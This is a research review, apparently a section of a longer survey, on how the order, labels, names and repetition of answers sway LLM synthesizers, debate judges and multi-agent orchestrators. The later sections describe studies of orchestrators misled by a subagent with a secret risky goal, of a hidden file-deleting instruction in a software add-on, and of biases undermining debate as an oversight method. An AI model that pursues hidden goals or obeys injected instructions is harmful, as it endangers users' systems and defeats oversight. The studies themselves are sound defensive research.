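Ensembles let researchers measure whether order changes correctness. In a design called *mixture-of-agents*, several models, the proposers, answer a question independently. A synthesizer then reads their answers and reasoning and writes its own answer. Some versions repeat this in layers, with several synthesizers passing their answers to the next layer. The main advantage over a vote is that the synthesizer can reject a popular answer if the reasoning behind it is poor.

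Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, mainly studied how to choose the proposers, but they also tested the order of the answers. Their synthesizer, the 14-billion-parameter model AceReason-Nemotron, read answers from five older models of unequal ability, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They listed the answers from the least accurate proposer to the most accurate, in the reverse order, or in random order. They ran each version with and without a statement of each proposer's accuracy.

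The questions came from AIME, a set of competition maths problems that the researchers made multiple-choice; CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect; and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table gives the synthesizer's accuracy.

| Order of proposers | AIME, accuracies hidden | AIME, shown | CLadder, hidden | CLadder, shown | MMLU-Pro, hidden | MMLU-Pro, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
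| Strongest last | 52.4% | 52.6% | 80.6% | 77.3% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Strongest first | 50.0% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 38.5% | 44.9% |
| Random | 49.8% | 53.8% | 79.8% | 77.4% | 40.1% | 44.8% |

Without the accuracy figures, putting the strongest proposers last instead of first raised accuracy by 2.4 points on AIME, 1.4 on CLadder and 2.1 on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to recency. The result is consistent with the advantage of the "Truth Last" arrangement, but here the researchers ordered proposers by general accuracy, so they did not need to know the right answer to each question.

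Recency alone does not explain all the results in the table. If later answers had more influence, a random order should score between the other two orders. On AIME, it scored slightly below the other two when the accuracies were hidden and 1.2 points above both when the accuracies were shown. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, so differences of a point or two may be partly due to chance.

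Showing the accuracies did not reliably remove the order effect either. The difference between strongest last and strongest first disappeared on MMLU-Pro, stayed at 1.4 points on CLadder, and grew to 3.0 points on AIME. Showing the accuracies had a larger effect than order on two of the benchmarks, raising accuracy by 4 to 6 points on MMLU-Pro and lowering it by 2 to 3 points on CLadder.

These averages may understate how much order mattered on disputed questions. When all five proposers agree, rearranging their answers is unlikely to change the result, so most of the effect probably came from questions where they disagreed. Changes in opposite directions may also have cancelled out in the averages.

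Even so, the choice of proposers mattered much more than their order. In the paper's main comparison on MMLU-Pro, the same synthesizer read answers from five proposers in random order, and its accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 76.5% depending on how the five were chosen. In the order test, it scored at most 44.9%, below the 52% it achieved on the benchmark by answering alone. Rearranging a poor set of answers recovered only a small part of that loss.

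### Candidates in a fixed order

Some high-scoring systems have used a single order without measuring its effect. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for solving a benchmark of visual puzzles. It produced up to 29 candidate solutions for each puzzle, using text, images and code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates with their reasoning and chose two answers each, which were combined into two final guesses. The system solved 72.9% of the benchmark's non-public tasks, the highest verified score when the results came out in February 2026.

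Land acknowledges that the system gave all three judges the candidates in the same fixed order. Any preference for certain positions would therefore have pushed the judges in the same direction, and combining their choices would not have cancelled it.

Such a preference could have affected which answers the system selected. On the public version of the benchmark, the system failed to select an available correct answer in 17 of 167 cases. In seven other cases, the judges found a correct answer that a majority vote would have missed. Land attributes several of the 17 failures to ambiguous puzzles in which the judges favoured the most popular interpretation. Nobody has measured how many depended on the order of the candidates.

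In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt a problem 8 or 16 times. They shuffle shortened versions of the attempts to avoid a bias towards particular positions, then ask a model to produce a final answer from them. Their main experiments do not include an unshuffled version for comparison. A single random shuffle is easy to add and stops the system from consistently favouring, say, the first attempt to finish, but the answer to a particular question may still depend on the order the shuffle produces.

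Wang and colleagues' results also show why an order test needs repeated runs. They took eight attempts by GPT-5 at each problem in BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, and generated four synthesized answers per problem from those attempts. Majority voting scored 67.0%, the synthesized answers averaged 79.5%, and at least one of the four was right on 83.0% of problems. So on some problems the model reached both right and wrong final answers from the same set of attempts.

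### Emphasis and correctness

Order can change both emphasis and correctness, but the evidence for a change in emphasis is stronger. Ma found a statistically significant lean towards the first article for all three stances, and Olabisi and Agrawal found large effects in some older models. For correctness, Zhang and colleagues found differences of up to three points with one synthesizer. Ma found no effect on factual consistency, but used a measure that was unlikely to detect one.

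The difference may come partly from the form of the output. Suppose a synthesizer reads five answers, each either A or B, and gives the last one double weight.

| Answers | Last answer read | A's share of the weight | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A, one B | A | 83% | A |
| Four A, one B | B | 67% | A |
| Three A, two B | A | 67% | A |
| Three A, two B | B | 50% | Tie |

If a summary gave each answer space in proportion to its weight, changing the order would change the summary in both cases. The final choice could change only in the close case, where the original split is three to two. A position preference that clearly affects summaries may therefore have little effect on measured accuracy.

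A summary can also mislead without containing a false sentence. If it omits that the survey's sensor was faulty, every statement about the bridge may be true, but the reader has no reason to doubt the 40-tonne limit. An entailment measure would not penalise this omission, because it checks only whether the sources support what the summary includes.

A change in emphasis can cause an error at the next step. Suppose an agent uses the summary to decide whether a 30-tonne lorry may cross the bridge. If it relies on whichever figure comes first, it will allow the lorry to cross after reading one version and refuse after reading the other.

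## Whether the first or the last argument wins before a judge

Experiments on debate judges often find that "the first side" or "the last side" has an advantage, but those phrases can mean three different things. Suppose Ana argues that a damaged bridge should close and Ben argues that it should stay open.

- *Speaking order* is the order of the speeches. Ana opens and Ben replies.
- *Listing order* is the order in which the prompt names the possible winners. The question after the transcript might be "Who won, Ben or Ana?", which puts Ben first even though Ana spoke first.
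- A *label* is the name that the prompt gives a side. A model may prefer the letter B to the letter A, whichever debater it stands for.

Many experiments change speaking order, debater label and option position at the same time. If Debater A always speaks first and is always the first option, a judge that picks A too often could be reacting to any of the three.

When two sides alternate and make the same number of speeches, the side that opens never has the last word. A measured advantage for the first speaker is therefore the benefit of opening minus the benefit of closing. A result near zero could come from two large benefits that cancel out.

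### The belief-adjustment model

In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of human judgement that predicts primacy in some conditions and recency in others. It describes a belief S, between 0 and 1, that a person revises after each piece of evidence:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × (s_k − R)

Here s_k is the strength of the kth piece of evidence, R is the reference point for judging it, and w_k is the weight it receives. When people judge whether evidence counts for or against a claim, R is 0 and s_k runs from −1 to 1. The weight depends on what the person already believes:

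w_k = α × S_(k−1) for evidence against the claim

w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1)) for evidence in favour

The constants α and β measure how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence. Evidence against a claim lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, because the strong belief has more room to drop.

Suppose a judge starts undecided, at 0.5, and hears one argument for closing the bridge and one against. Both arguments have a strength of 0.6, and both sensitivities are 1.

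| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The last argument wins in both orders. With both sensitivities at 1, the difference between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so two strong arguments produce a larger order effect than two weak ones.

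The first argument can also win under the same formula. If the judge's sensitivity to the second argument falls to 0.3, the final belief is 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.66 when the argument in favour comes first, and 0.34 when it comes second. In this example, the first argument wins instead of the last when this sensitivity is below 0.625.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy in long series of evidence, because attention fades. They also expected it when people give a single judgement after a few simple items, because people anchor on the first item and adjust too little for the rest. They expected recency when people update their opinion after every item, or when the items are so complex that people have to work through them one at a time.

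A judge who gives one verdict after several complex speeches should therefore favour the last speaker, unless the debate is long enough for attention to fade. Because the model allows either outcome, it is hard to refute with debate results alone. Primacy in one debate and recency in another don't confirm it either, unless someone has also measured the judge's sensitivity.

### GPT-3.5 favoured the side that closed

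One early test of model judges separated the three influences. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) used written debates from debate.org, where audiences had voted for a winner. They selected about 1,300 debates so that Pro and Con each opened half the time and won half the time.

To test the effect of speaking order, they always listed Pro first and compared debates in which Pro spoke last with debates in which Con spoke last. They repeated this with four sets of labels. The shares below come from their counts of GPT-3.5's verdicts. An unbiased judge would score about 50% in both columns.

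| Labels for Pro and Con | Verdicts for the side that closed | Verdicts for Con |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 64% | 53% |
| P and C | 67% | 54% |
| 1 and −1 | 63% | 76% |
| Pro and Con | 64% | 50% |

The advantage of closing was similar with every set of labels. The label −1 had a strong effect of its own, and GPT-3.5 chose Con about three-quarters of the time when Con had that label. In a separate comparison, moving Con from first to second in the list also made the model choose it more often with every set of labels. Even after the researchers shuffled the labels and the listing order, the model still chose Pro more often, perhaps because it tended to agree with the motion.

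Favouring the closing side can be reasonable, because a closing speaker can answer the opponent without facing a reply, and the website's audiences may have rewarded this. In a larger set of 6,058 debates, always picking the closing side matched the audience's verdict 67.5% of the time. In the balanced sample, closing no longer predicted the verdict, so the model's preference for the closing side did not help it. But the study compared different debates rather than the same speeches in both orders, and it measured agreement with an audience, not whether the winning side was right.

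### Swapping two debaters who wrote at the same time

Reversing a finished debate usually puts replies before the arguments they answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reduced this problem by having both debaters write at the same time. Each debater argued for a different answer to a question about a science-fiction story, and could see the other's arguments from earlier rounds but not from the current one. The judge could not read the story and had to rely on the debaters' arguments and quotations.

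Khan and colleagues found position bias in all their model judges, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo. An untuned version of GPT-4 always predicted A. GPT-4-Turbo was less affected. It was usually less confident on debates where swapping the sides reversed its verdict, as expected in close calls. But in a quarter of those cases it was more than 98% confident, so checking for low confidence would have missed some unstable verdicts.

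To correct for the bias, they had the model judge every debate twice, once as written and once with the debaters swapped, and counted both verdicts. If Debater A were always right, a judge that always picked A would score 100% on the original debates but only 50% once the swapped ones were included. The debaters' instructions didn't mention the letters A and B or the opponents' names, so their speeches still made sense after the swap.

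Averaging over both orders makes the accuracy figures fairer, but it doesn't show which influence caused the bias. Debater A always spoke first and argued for answer A, so each swap changed the speaking order, the listing order and the label together. Averaging also leaves the individual verdicts unstable. A judge that gets a debate right in one order and wrong in the other receives half a point.

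### Reversing the order and running the debate again

A later test changed both what the debaters wrote and how the judges read it. In *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), copies of GPT-4o debate whether a news story is real or fake. Five judges then score the sides on factuality, sources, reasoning, clarity and ethics. Each judge divides seven points between the two sides, and the total of 35 rules out a tie.

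Reversing the speaking order changed 12 of 200 verdicts, or 6%. In a separate test, Han and colleagues kept the order but renamed the Affirmative and Negative sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic", which changed nine verdicts.

The paper concludes that the system resists both kinds of bias. The true effect of speaking order may be smaller than 6%, because some verdicts would probably change if the same debate ran again unchanged. The renaming test gives a rough idea of this variation. Speaking order changed only three more verdicts than new labels did, a difference that could easily be chance.

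The changed verdicts were close. None involved a shift of more than five points, so the original winner had at most 22 of the 35. The results don't show that speaking order would have so little effect on evenly matched debates, and we can't tell from the number of changed verdicts whether the first or the last speaker gained.

### Good options and poor options

The direction of the bias can depend on how good the options are. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked three small models to choose the stronger of two résumés, or the better of two wall colours for a child's room. They sorted the résumés and colours into four quality levels and paired only options from the same level. All three models favoured the first option at the highest level and the second at the lowest, but they switched at different points:

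| Model | Levels where it favoured the first colour | Levels where it favoured the first résumé |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Top two | Top one |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Top one | Top one |
| Llama 3 8B | Top three | Top two |

At all other levels, the models favoured the second option. A test that mixed good and poor options could therefore show almost no overall preference.

Among three good options, the models again favoured the first. When the options were poorer, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle one. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour at the second-lowest quality level. Comparing only the first and last positions can therefore miss a judge's preference when there are more than two candidates.

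A preference for a position does little harm if it only settles ties. Yin and colleagues asked whether it also overrides real preferences, which they call *fragile* when order can reverse them. They illustrate this with a hypothetical model that assigns a value of 5 to option a and 5.1 to option b, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero, it always picks the first option, just as it would if the two values were equal.

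Adding random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's score makes the model pick a 62.5% of the time when a comes first and b 87.5% of the time when b comes first. Across both orders, the model picks b 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for b that position had hidden.

This test covered 12 combinations of model and colour level. At temperature zero, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every level. At a higher temperature, eight of the 12 combinations showed a statistically significant preference for a particular colour. In those cases, order did more than break ties, and it sometimes made the model choose the colour it otherwise preferred less.

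These results come from comparisons of résumés and colours, so they may not carry over to debates, where speakers respond to each other's arguments. If they did, a judge would favour the first speaker when both cases were strong and the last when both were weak. In the belief-adjustment example, by contrast, stronger arguments gave the last speaker a larger advantage. A debate experiment that varied the strength of both cases could test the two predictions.

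### Human judges and four detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that people may have a large bias towards the first speaker. They took four short detective stories with known solutions and had two models debate each case. One argued that the real culprit was guilty, and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each model gave three speeches, first describing the facts, then making its accusation and finally answering the other side.

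The final analysis covered 369 people. Each read one debate, without seeing the original story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

Participants chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when wrong. Overall, they were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The study was mainly about rhetorical tricks, such as jargon and logical fallacies, in some of the speeches. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 points on average, much less than the 22-point difference associated with speaking order.

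The first speaker was always Side A, so speaking order changed together with the label. A more serious weakness is that the true side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. The 22-point difference is therefore between people who judged different stories, and it could have arisen because the stories where the true side spoke first were easier.

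Liu and colleagues argue that their design avoids this problem because the true side spoke first in half the stories, but that can't make the two pairs of stories equally difficult. Even if order made no difference and the researchers had assigned it at random, the two stories with the highest accuracy would both have the true side first one time in six. The study's very small p-value doesn't remove this doubt, because it was calculated as if each of the 369 people were a separate test of order, when there were only four stories.

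The paper has two other clues to how hard the stories were. Visitors to a mystery website had read the full stories and voted on which suspects were guilty, and the researchers also gave the debates to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The readers' column in the table shows the culprit's share of the guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate. The human accuracy figures cover the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, and the model results cover only debates without rhetorical tricks.

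| Story | True side spoke | Readers' votes for the culprit | Human judges correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 29% | 3 of 6 |

Readers found two of the stories easy (the quarterback and the trophy) and two hard (the necklace and the briefcase). Within each pair, human judges did much better on the story in which the true side spoke first, by 21 points in the easy pair and 37 in the hard pair. This suggests that speaking first helped, and that the stories' difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference.

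But a story can be easy to solve when read in full and still hard to judge from a debate. The detective in *The Missing Briefcase* finds the thief by ruling out three of the four porters on a train. The debate concerned only two of them, and much of the evidence against the real thief was an aloof manner and a well-fitted uniform. An experiment could avoid this uncertainty by holding two debates about each story, with a different side opening each one.

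The six models did not share the human preference for the first speaker. On the four debates without rhetorical tricks, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, while the models did so in 9 of 24 verdicts (38%). Both groups judged the same debates, so the stories' difficulty could explain the contrast only if people and models found different cases convincing, which may well have happened with just four debates.

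The human result also conflicts with the simplest reading of the belief-adjustment model, which predicts a recency effect when people hear a few complex speeches. Participants may have formed an opinion from the opening account of the facts and then given the later speeches less weight, as would happen if their sensitivity to new evidence fell over time. Liu and colleagues recorded only a final verdict, so the study can't show when people made up their minds.

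Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found little position bias in human judges of their debates. The judges were right 88% of the time, and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the story. Better evidence may have left fewer close cases. The two studies differ in many other ways, including how they selected their judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### Panels of judges

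Whether adding judges reduces bias depends on how they work together. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two arrangements for choosing the better of two answers. In the first, a judge gives a verdict, a critic challenges it, and the judge then keeps or revises it. In the second, several judges work independently, and a *meta-judge* reads their verdicts before making the final decision.

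They measured how often the verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two answers. The table shows the results on 480 pairs of answers for one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with four critics.

| Critic | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the judge | 77% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 62% | 64% |
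| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 59% | 62% |

Debate made the verdicts less consistent whichever model was the critic, and two more rounds restored little of the lost consistency. DeepSeek-V3 reduced consistency most, raising the share of changed verdicts from 23% to 41% in one round. Every critic also reduced consistency on a second set of 439 pairs. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies position bias.

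Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because a verdict can change for reasons other than order. The researchers encouraged the critic to disagree, which could push an uncertain judge either way. They also ran a test in which they left the answers in place but told the judge to work through the task before comparing them. Alone, the judge gave the same verdict 80% of the time after this change, compared with 64% to 75% after one round of debate. This drop is similar to the one for swapped answers, so debate may have made the judge less stable in general without strengthening its preference for a position.

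The meta-judge did better. Its position bias was about the same as a single judge's when it had to select one of the existing verdicts, and lower when it read them and then wrote its own. Ma and colleagues shuffled the judges' reports to limit the meta-judge's position bias.

The meta-judge's advantage may come from parallel combination, since no judge could sway another. But independence is not enough if all the judges share the same preference and read the answers in the same order. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each judge has a 60% chance of picking the first. A majority vote among independent judges then makes the shared preference stronger:

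| Judges | Chance that the majority picks the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 9 | 73% |

Voting strengthens any tendency the judges share, including a tendency to be right. Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of up to six human judges on each question, giving more weight to confident ones, and accuracy on debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Their judges usually made errors specific to one person or one debate, such as missing a key piece of evidence, and other judges can outvote such errors.

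## Whether position matters more than length, names and confidence when an agent combines reports

A meta-judge reads other judges' finished verdicts, whereas an orchestrator often starts combining reports before all the work is done. Its agents, called workers or subagents, generally can't see the whole task, so a failure by the orchestrator affects all of them, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out.

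Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HTN-Orchestrate*, set out one version step by step:

1. The orchestrator reads the reports it has so far and a list of the work still under way.
2. It sends out more workers, waits for progress, or finishes.
3. Reports come in as workers complete them. An early report can lead to a new task while other workers are still busy.
4. When the orchestrator decides to finish, it stops any workers it no longer needs and writes a result from the reports it has.

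In *ODSA* (2026), the whole process is one running conversation in which the workers' solutions arrive as a message and the orchestrator replies with its next instructions. These systems can be large. The Chinese developer Moonshot reports up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 system, according to Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). *SwarmBench* (2026), which used a model to score ten orchestrators, found them better at creating and assigning subtasks than at integrating the results.

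### Why arrival order is rarely neutral

Arrival order mostly reflects how long each job took, and a quick report is not necessarily reliable. Suppose an orchestrator must find out whether a 30-tonne lorry can cross the bridge from the earlier examples. One worker looks up the official limit and returns within seconds with 40 tonnes. Another reads the survey behind that figure and takes ten minutes to find the faulty sensor. If the orchestrator reads "40 tonnes" first, it may consider the question settled, stop the second worker and approve the crossing. If the survey report arrives first, it may send a third worker to look for a newer measurement, and that worker finds the figure of 25 tonnes.

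As in sequential exchange, the two runs end with different sets of reports, so the difference between them is not purely an effect of reading order. Saving the reports from one run and shuffling them before the agent reads them would isolate that effect.

Another problem is that systems compress long histories, so a detail that seemed unimportant when it arrived may be gone by the time a later report makes it relevant. *AdaptOrch* (2026) describes a sequential mode that gives each agent the joined outputs of the agents it depends on, trimmed by relevance if they are too long for the model. Deng and colleagues' system passes only a summary of each finished subtask to the planner above.

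Some reports never reach the orchestrator. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model GLM-4.7, acting as orchestrator, asked one subagent to inspect an unfamiliar software archive and another to install it. The inspection result never arrived because the system hit a limit on model requests. The archive was malicious, but the orchestrator accepted the installation after checking only that the installed files existed.

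### Swapping two search results

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how strongly early evidence influences an agent that is still gathering more. They generated 200 small fictional worlds for this test, each with about 20 short documents. One question was who had directed an invented symposium in 2003. Three documents supported the right person, two supported a wrong one, and the rest were irrelevant.

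The agent's first search returned one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu ran each question twice, once with the wrong candidate's document first and once with the right candidate's first. The agent had three actions, enough to search once and open two documents. In a comparison test without search, the agent received the full text of all five relevant documents, again with either a wrong or a right one first.

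The second and third columns show how many percentage points more often a model adopted the wrong candidate when the wrong document came first. The last three columns cover only the search runs with the wrong document first, about 200 per model.

| Model | Effect when searching | Effect with all evidence supplied | Runs that opened the right document | Wrong after opening it | Wrong without opening it |
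|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 175 | 12% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 190 | 16% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 165 | 34% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 58 | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 198 | 41% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 193 | 69% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 159 | 22% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 192 | 4% | 100% |
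| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 181 | 66% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5, the tenth model, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain.

The search effect was statistically significant in all nine models. GLM-5's figure is small partly because it declined to choose in 89% of its search runs. When the wrong document came first, it named an answer only about 9% of the time, and nearly all of those answers were wrong.

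The models failed at different stages. Opus 5 usually didn't open the right document, but it never adopted the wrong candidate when it did open it. MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the right document and still adopted the wrong candidate about two-thirds of the time. Across the nine models, roughly 70% of the wrong adoptions came from runs that had opened the right document. Some of those errors would have happened in either order. Also, a short preview in the search results often showed a document's answer, so a model could see the answer without opening the document.

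When agents received all the evidence, order made almost no difference except in Qwen3-Next. This doesn't prove that searching makes models more sensitive to order. An agent that searched once and opened both conflicting documents had one source for each candidate, so the evidence was evenly split. Agents that received everything had three documents for one candidate and two for the other. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two tests differ in the evidence available and in the effort needed to read it.

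The size of the effect also depended on details of the search tool. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 9 points in a comparable part of an earlier version and 46 points in the final version. Trusting the top result can be sensible with a real search engine, but an orchestrator has less reason to trust whichever worker finished first.

### What happens to an earlier view when a new report arrives

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for how a model revises its view when someone else suggests an answer. They tested it in more than ten million trials with twelve models:

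log-odds after = w × log-odds before + t

The log-odds compare the suggested answer with an alternative. The model keeps a share w of its earlier view, and the new evidence adds t. An ideal reasoner would have a w of 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured w ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, so the models gave up much of their earlier view.

The formula predicts a recency effect when it is applied to two reports in turn, meaning that the later report counts more. With w at 0.4, the second report cuts the first one's contribution from t to 0.4t and adds t of its own, so two agreeing reports contribute 1.4t rather than 2t. Kawada and Kellis did find order effects and diminishing returns when evidence arrived in sequence.

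The search agents favoured the first document instead. If they read the documents in the order listed, this formula can't fully explain their choices. Kawada and Kellis also found that models can recognise a wrong answer and still adopt it, which may help explain the errors that models made after opening the right document. On one type of logic problem, models adopted a suggested answer 93% to 100% of the time even though they had correctly rejected it in a separate check.

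### Early work shapes later searches

Xiao and Yu also tested the effect of suggesting a wrong answer, by adding a sentence such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure" to the question. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs in which a search returned any evidence for the right answer fell from 76% to 21%, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. The suggested name appeared in 79% of the model's searches, compared with 14% without the suggestion. The search tool matched words, so searching for the wrong person mostly returned documents about that person. An orchestrator that chooses its next tasks based on the first report could narrow its evidence in the same way, though models may trust a user's guess more than a worker's.

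This didn't happen to every model. The suggestion produced no detectable loss of accuracy in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

In another test, agents inherited a record of ten search steps that had led nowhere. Eight of nine models then switched to a productive line of search less often than after an irrelevant record of the same length. The gap was 4 to 17 percentage points for seven of them and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. Describing the record as the agent's own work or as another assistant's made no detectable difference. However, most models switched in more than 80% of runs even after the dead end, which may have left little room for the label to change the rate.

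### Exchanged model names

Names had a clearer effect in Mao and colleagues' study of orchestration. Their benchmark has 1,890 tasks based on 30 risky situations, such as a software add-on that contains a hidden instruction to delete files. The orchestrator can't change the files itself and has to work through four subagents. One secretly has a risky goal, while the others try to serve the user. The main results cover eight orchestrator models.

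Some tasks showed the subagents' real model names, and others swapped the names of two subagents. The orchestrators adopted the risky subagent's advice in 56.2% of tasks with real names and 70.8% with swapped names. When another report contradicted a subagent's advice, adoption still rose from 58.0% with real names to 69.9% with swapped names.

These figures may not isolate the effect of the name. In the paper's examples, the label changes together with the set of models that fill the four places, so some of the 14.6-point rise could come from differences in what the subagents wrote.

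Names also affected which subagent was consulted first. In tasks that labelled each subagent as a "frontier" or an "efficient" model, reversing the labels raised the share in which the risky subagent was consulted first from 12.3% to 33.9%. A favourable name can therefore also give an agent an early position, which makes the two advantages hard to separate. For example, corrections worked better when they came from a different model family than the orchestrator's. The risky advice remained the orchestrator's preferred response in 3.3% of tasks after these corrections, compared with 24.0% after same-family ones. But the risky subagent had also been consulted first in only 23.6% of the different-family cases, compared with 61.2% of the same-family ones.

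An independent check was associated with a larger difference than swapping names was. Orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 63.8% of unchecked tasks and 34.9% of checked ones. Mao and colleagues did not randomly assign checks to tasks, so the more careful orchestrators may have checked more often. They did control how many subagents an orchestrator had to consult. Orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 63.8% of tasks again when they could choose how many to ask, and in 33.5% when they had to ask all four. Yet the share of tasks in which the risk spread to the final result fell by only five percentage points.

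Timing may explain part of that gap. When all four subagents had replied and there was contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% if it came later. Once a dangerous action was complete, orchestrators rarely repaired the damage, and the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

### Hiding who wrote each answer

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, a paper later published at the 2026 ACL conference, tested a simpler label. Five copies of the same model answered a question. Each then saw its own answer and one other copy's answer, labelled as its own and a peer's, and answered again. When the two answers differed, the researchers recorded how often the agent adopted the peer's answer and how often it kept its own:

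gap = share adopting the peer's answer − share keeping their own

Because the agents are copies, neither answer should be better on average, so an unbiased agent should adopt its peer's answer about as often as it keeps its own. On medical questions, Qwen-32B adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time, a gap of 0.608. Without the labels, the figures were 51% and 49%, a gap of 0.024.

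The labels pushed agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. On the medical questions, removing the labels made Qwen-32B 64.3% less likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to switch from a wrong answer to a correct one.

Hiding the labels did not always produce balance. On the medical questions, Llama-8B went from favouring its peer's answer by 0.151 to favouring its own by 0.157. The experiment used only small open models and tested the words "self" and "peer" instead of brand names.

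Mao and colleagues hid subagents' model names from one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three agent programs. This improved 20 of 24 safety and quality scores, but end-of-task harm rose slightly in two of the three programs. Proving to the orchestrator that the names were genuine raised end-of-task harm in all three. Mao and colleagues suggest that the proof made the names more credible without making the advice better.

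### Three copies of one report

A claim can also gain influence when several agents repeat it, even if they all got it from the same source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, so the reports were the models' only information about them. The table shows how often three of the models accepted the claims.

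| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 0% |
| Three identical copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 50% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% |
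| Ten identical copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 85% |

Three copies from different outlets greatly increased acceptance by the two smaller models. Acceptance by Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant. For Llama 3.2, repetition alone had no effect, and the different outlet names produced the whole rise. Famous outlet names were no more persuasive than invented ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably used the warning that the copies shared one source.

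More copies did not always raise acceptance. Llama 3.2's acceptance fell from 71% with three copies to 44% with ten. Prompt length may explain much of this fall, because acceptance was only 40% when three copies were mixed with seven reports on other subjects, which made the prompt as long as the one with ten copies. Length can't explain phi4's fall from 90% to 50%, because phi4 accepted 93% of the claims when three copies were mixed with other reports.

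A model may be more likely to treat a repeated claim as confirmation when the wording changes. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an earlier study, GroupQA, in which paraphrased repetition could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit this pattern, while Llama 3.2 gave more weight to identical copies. Giving more weight to differently worded reports is not always a mistake, because they could come from independent sources.

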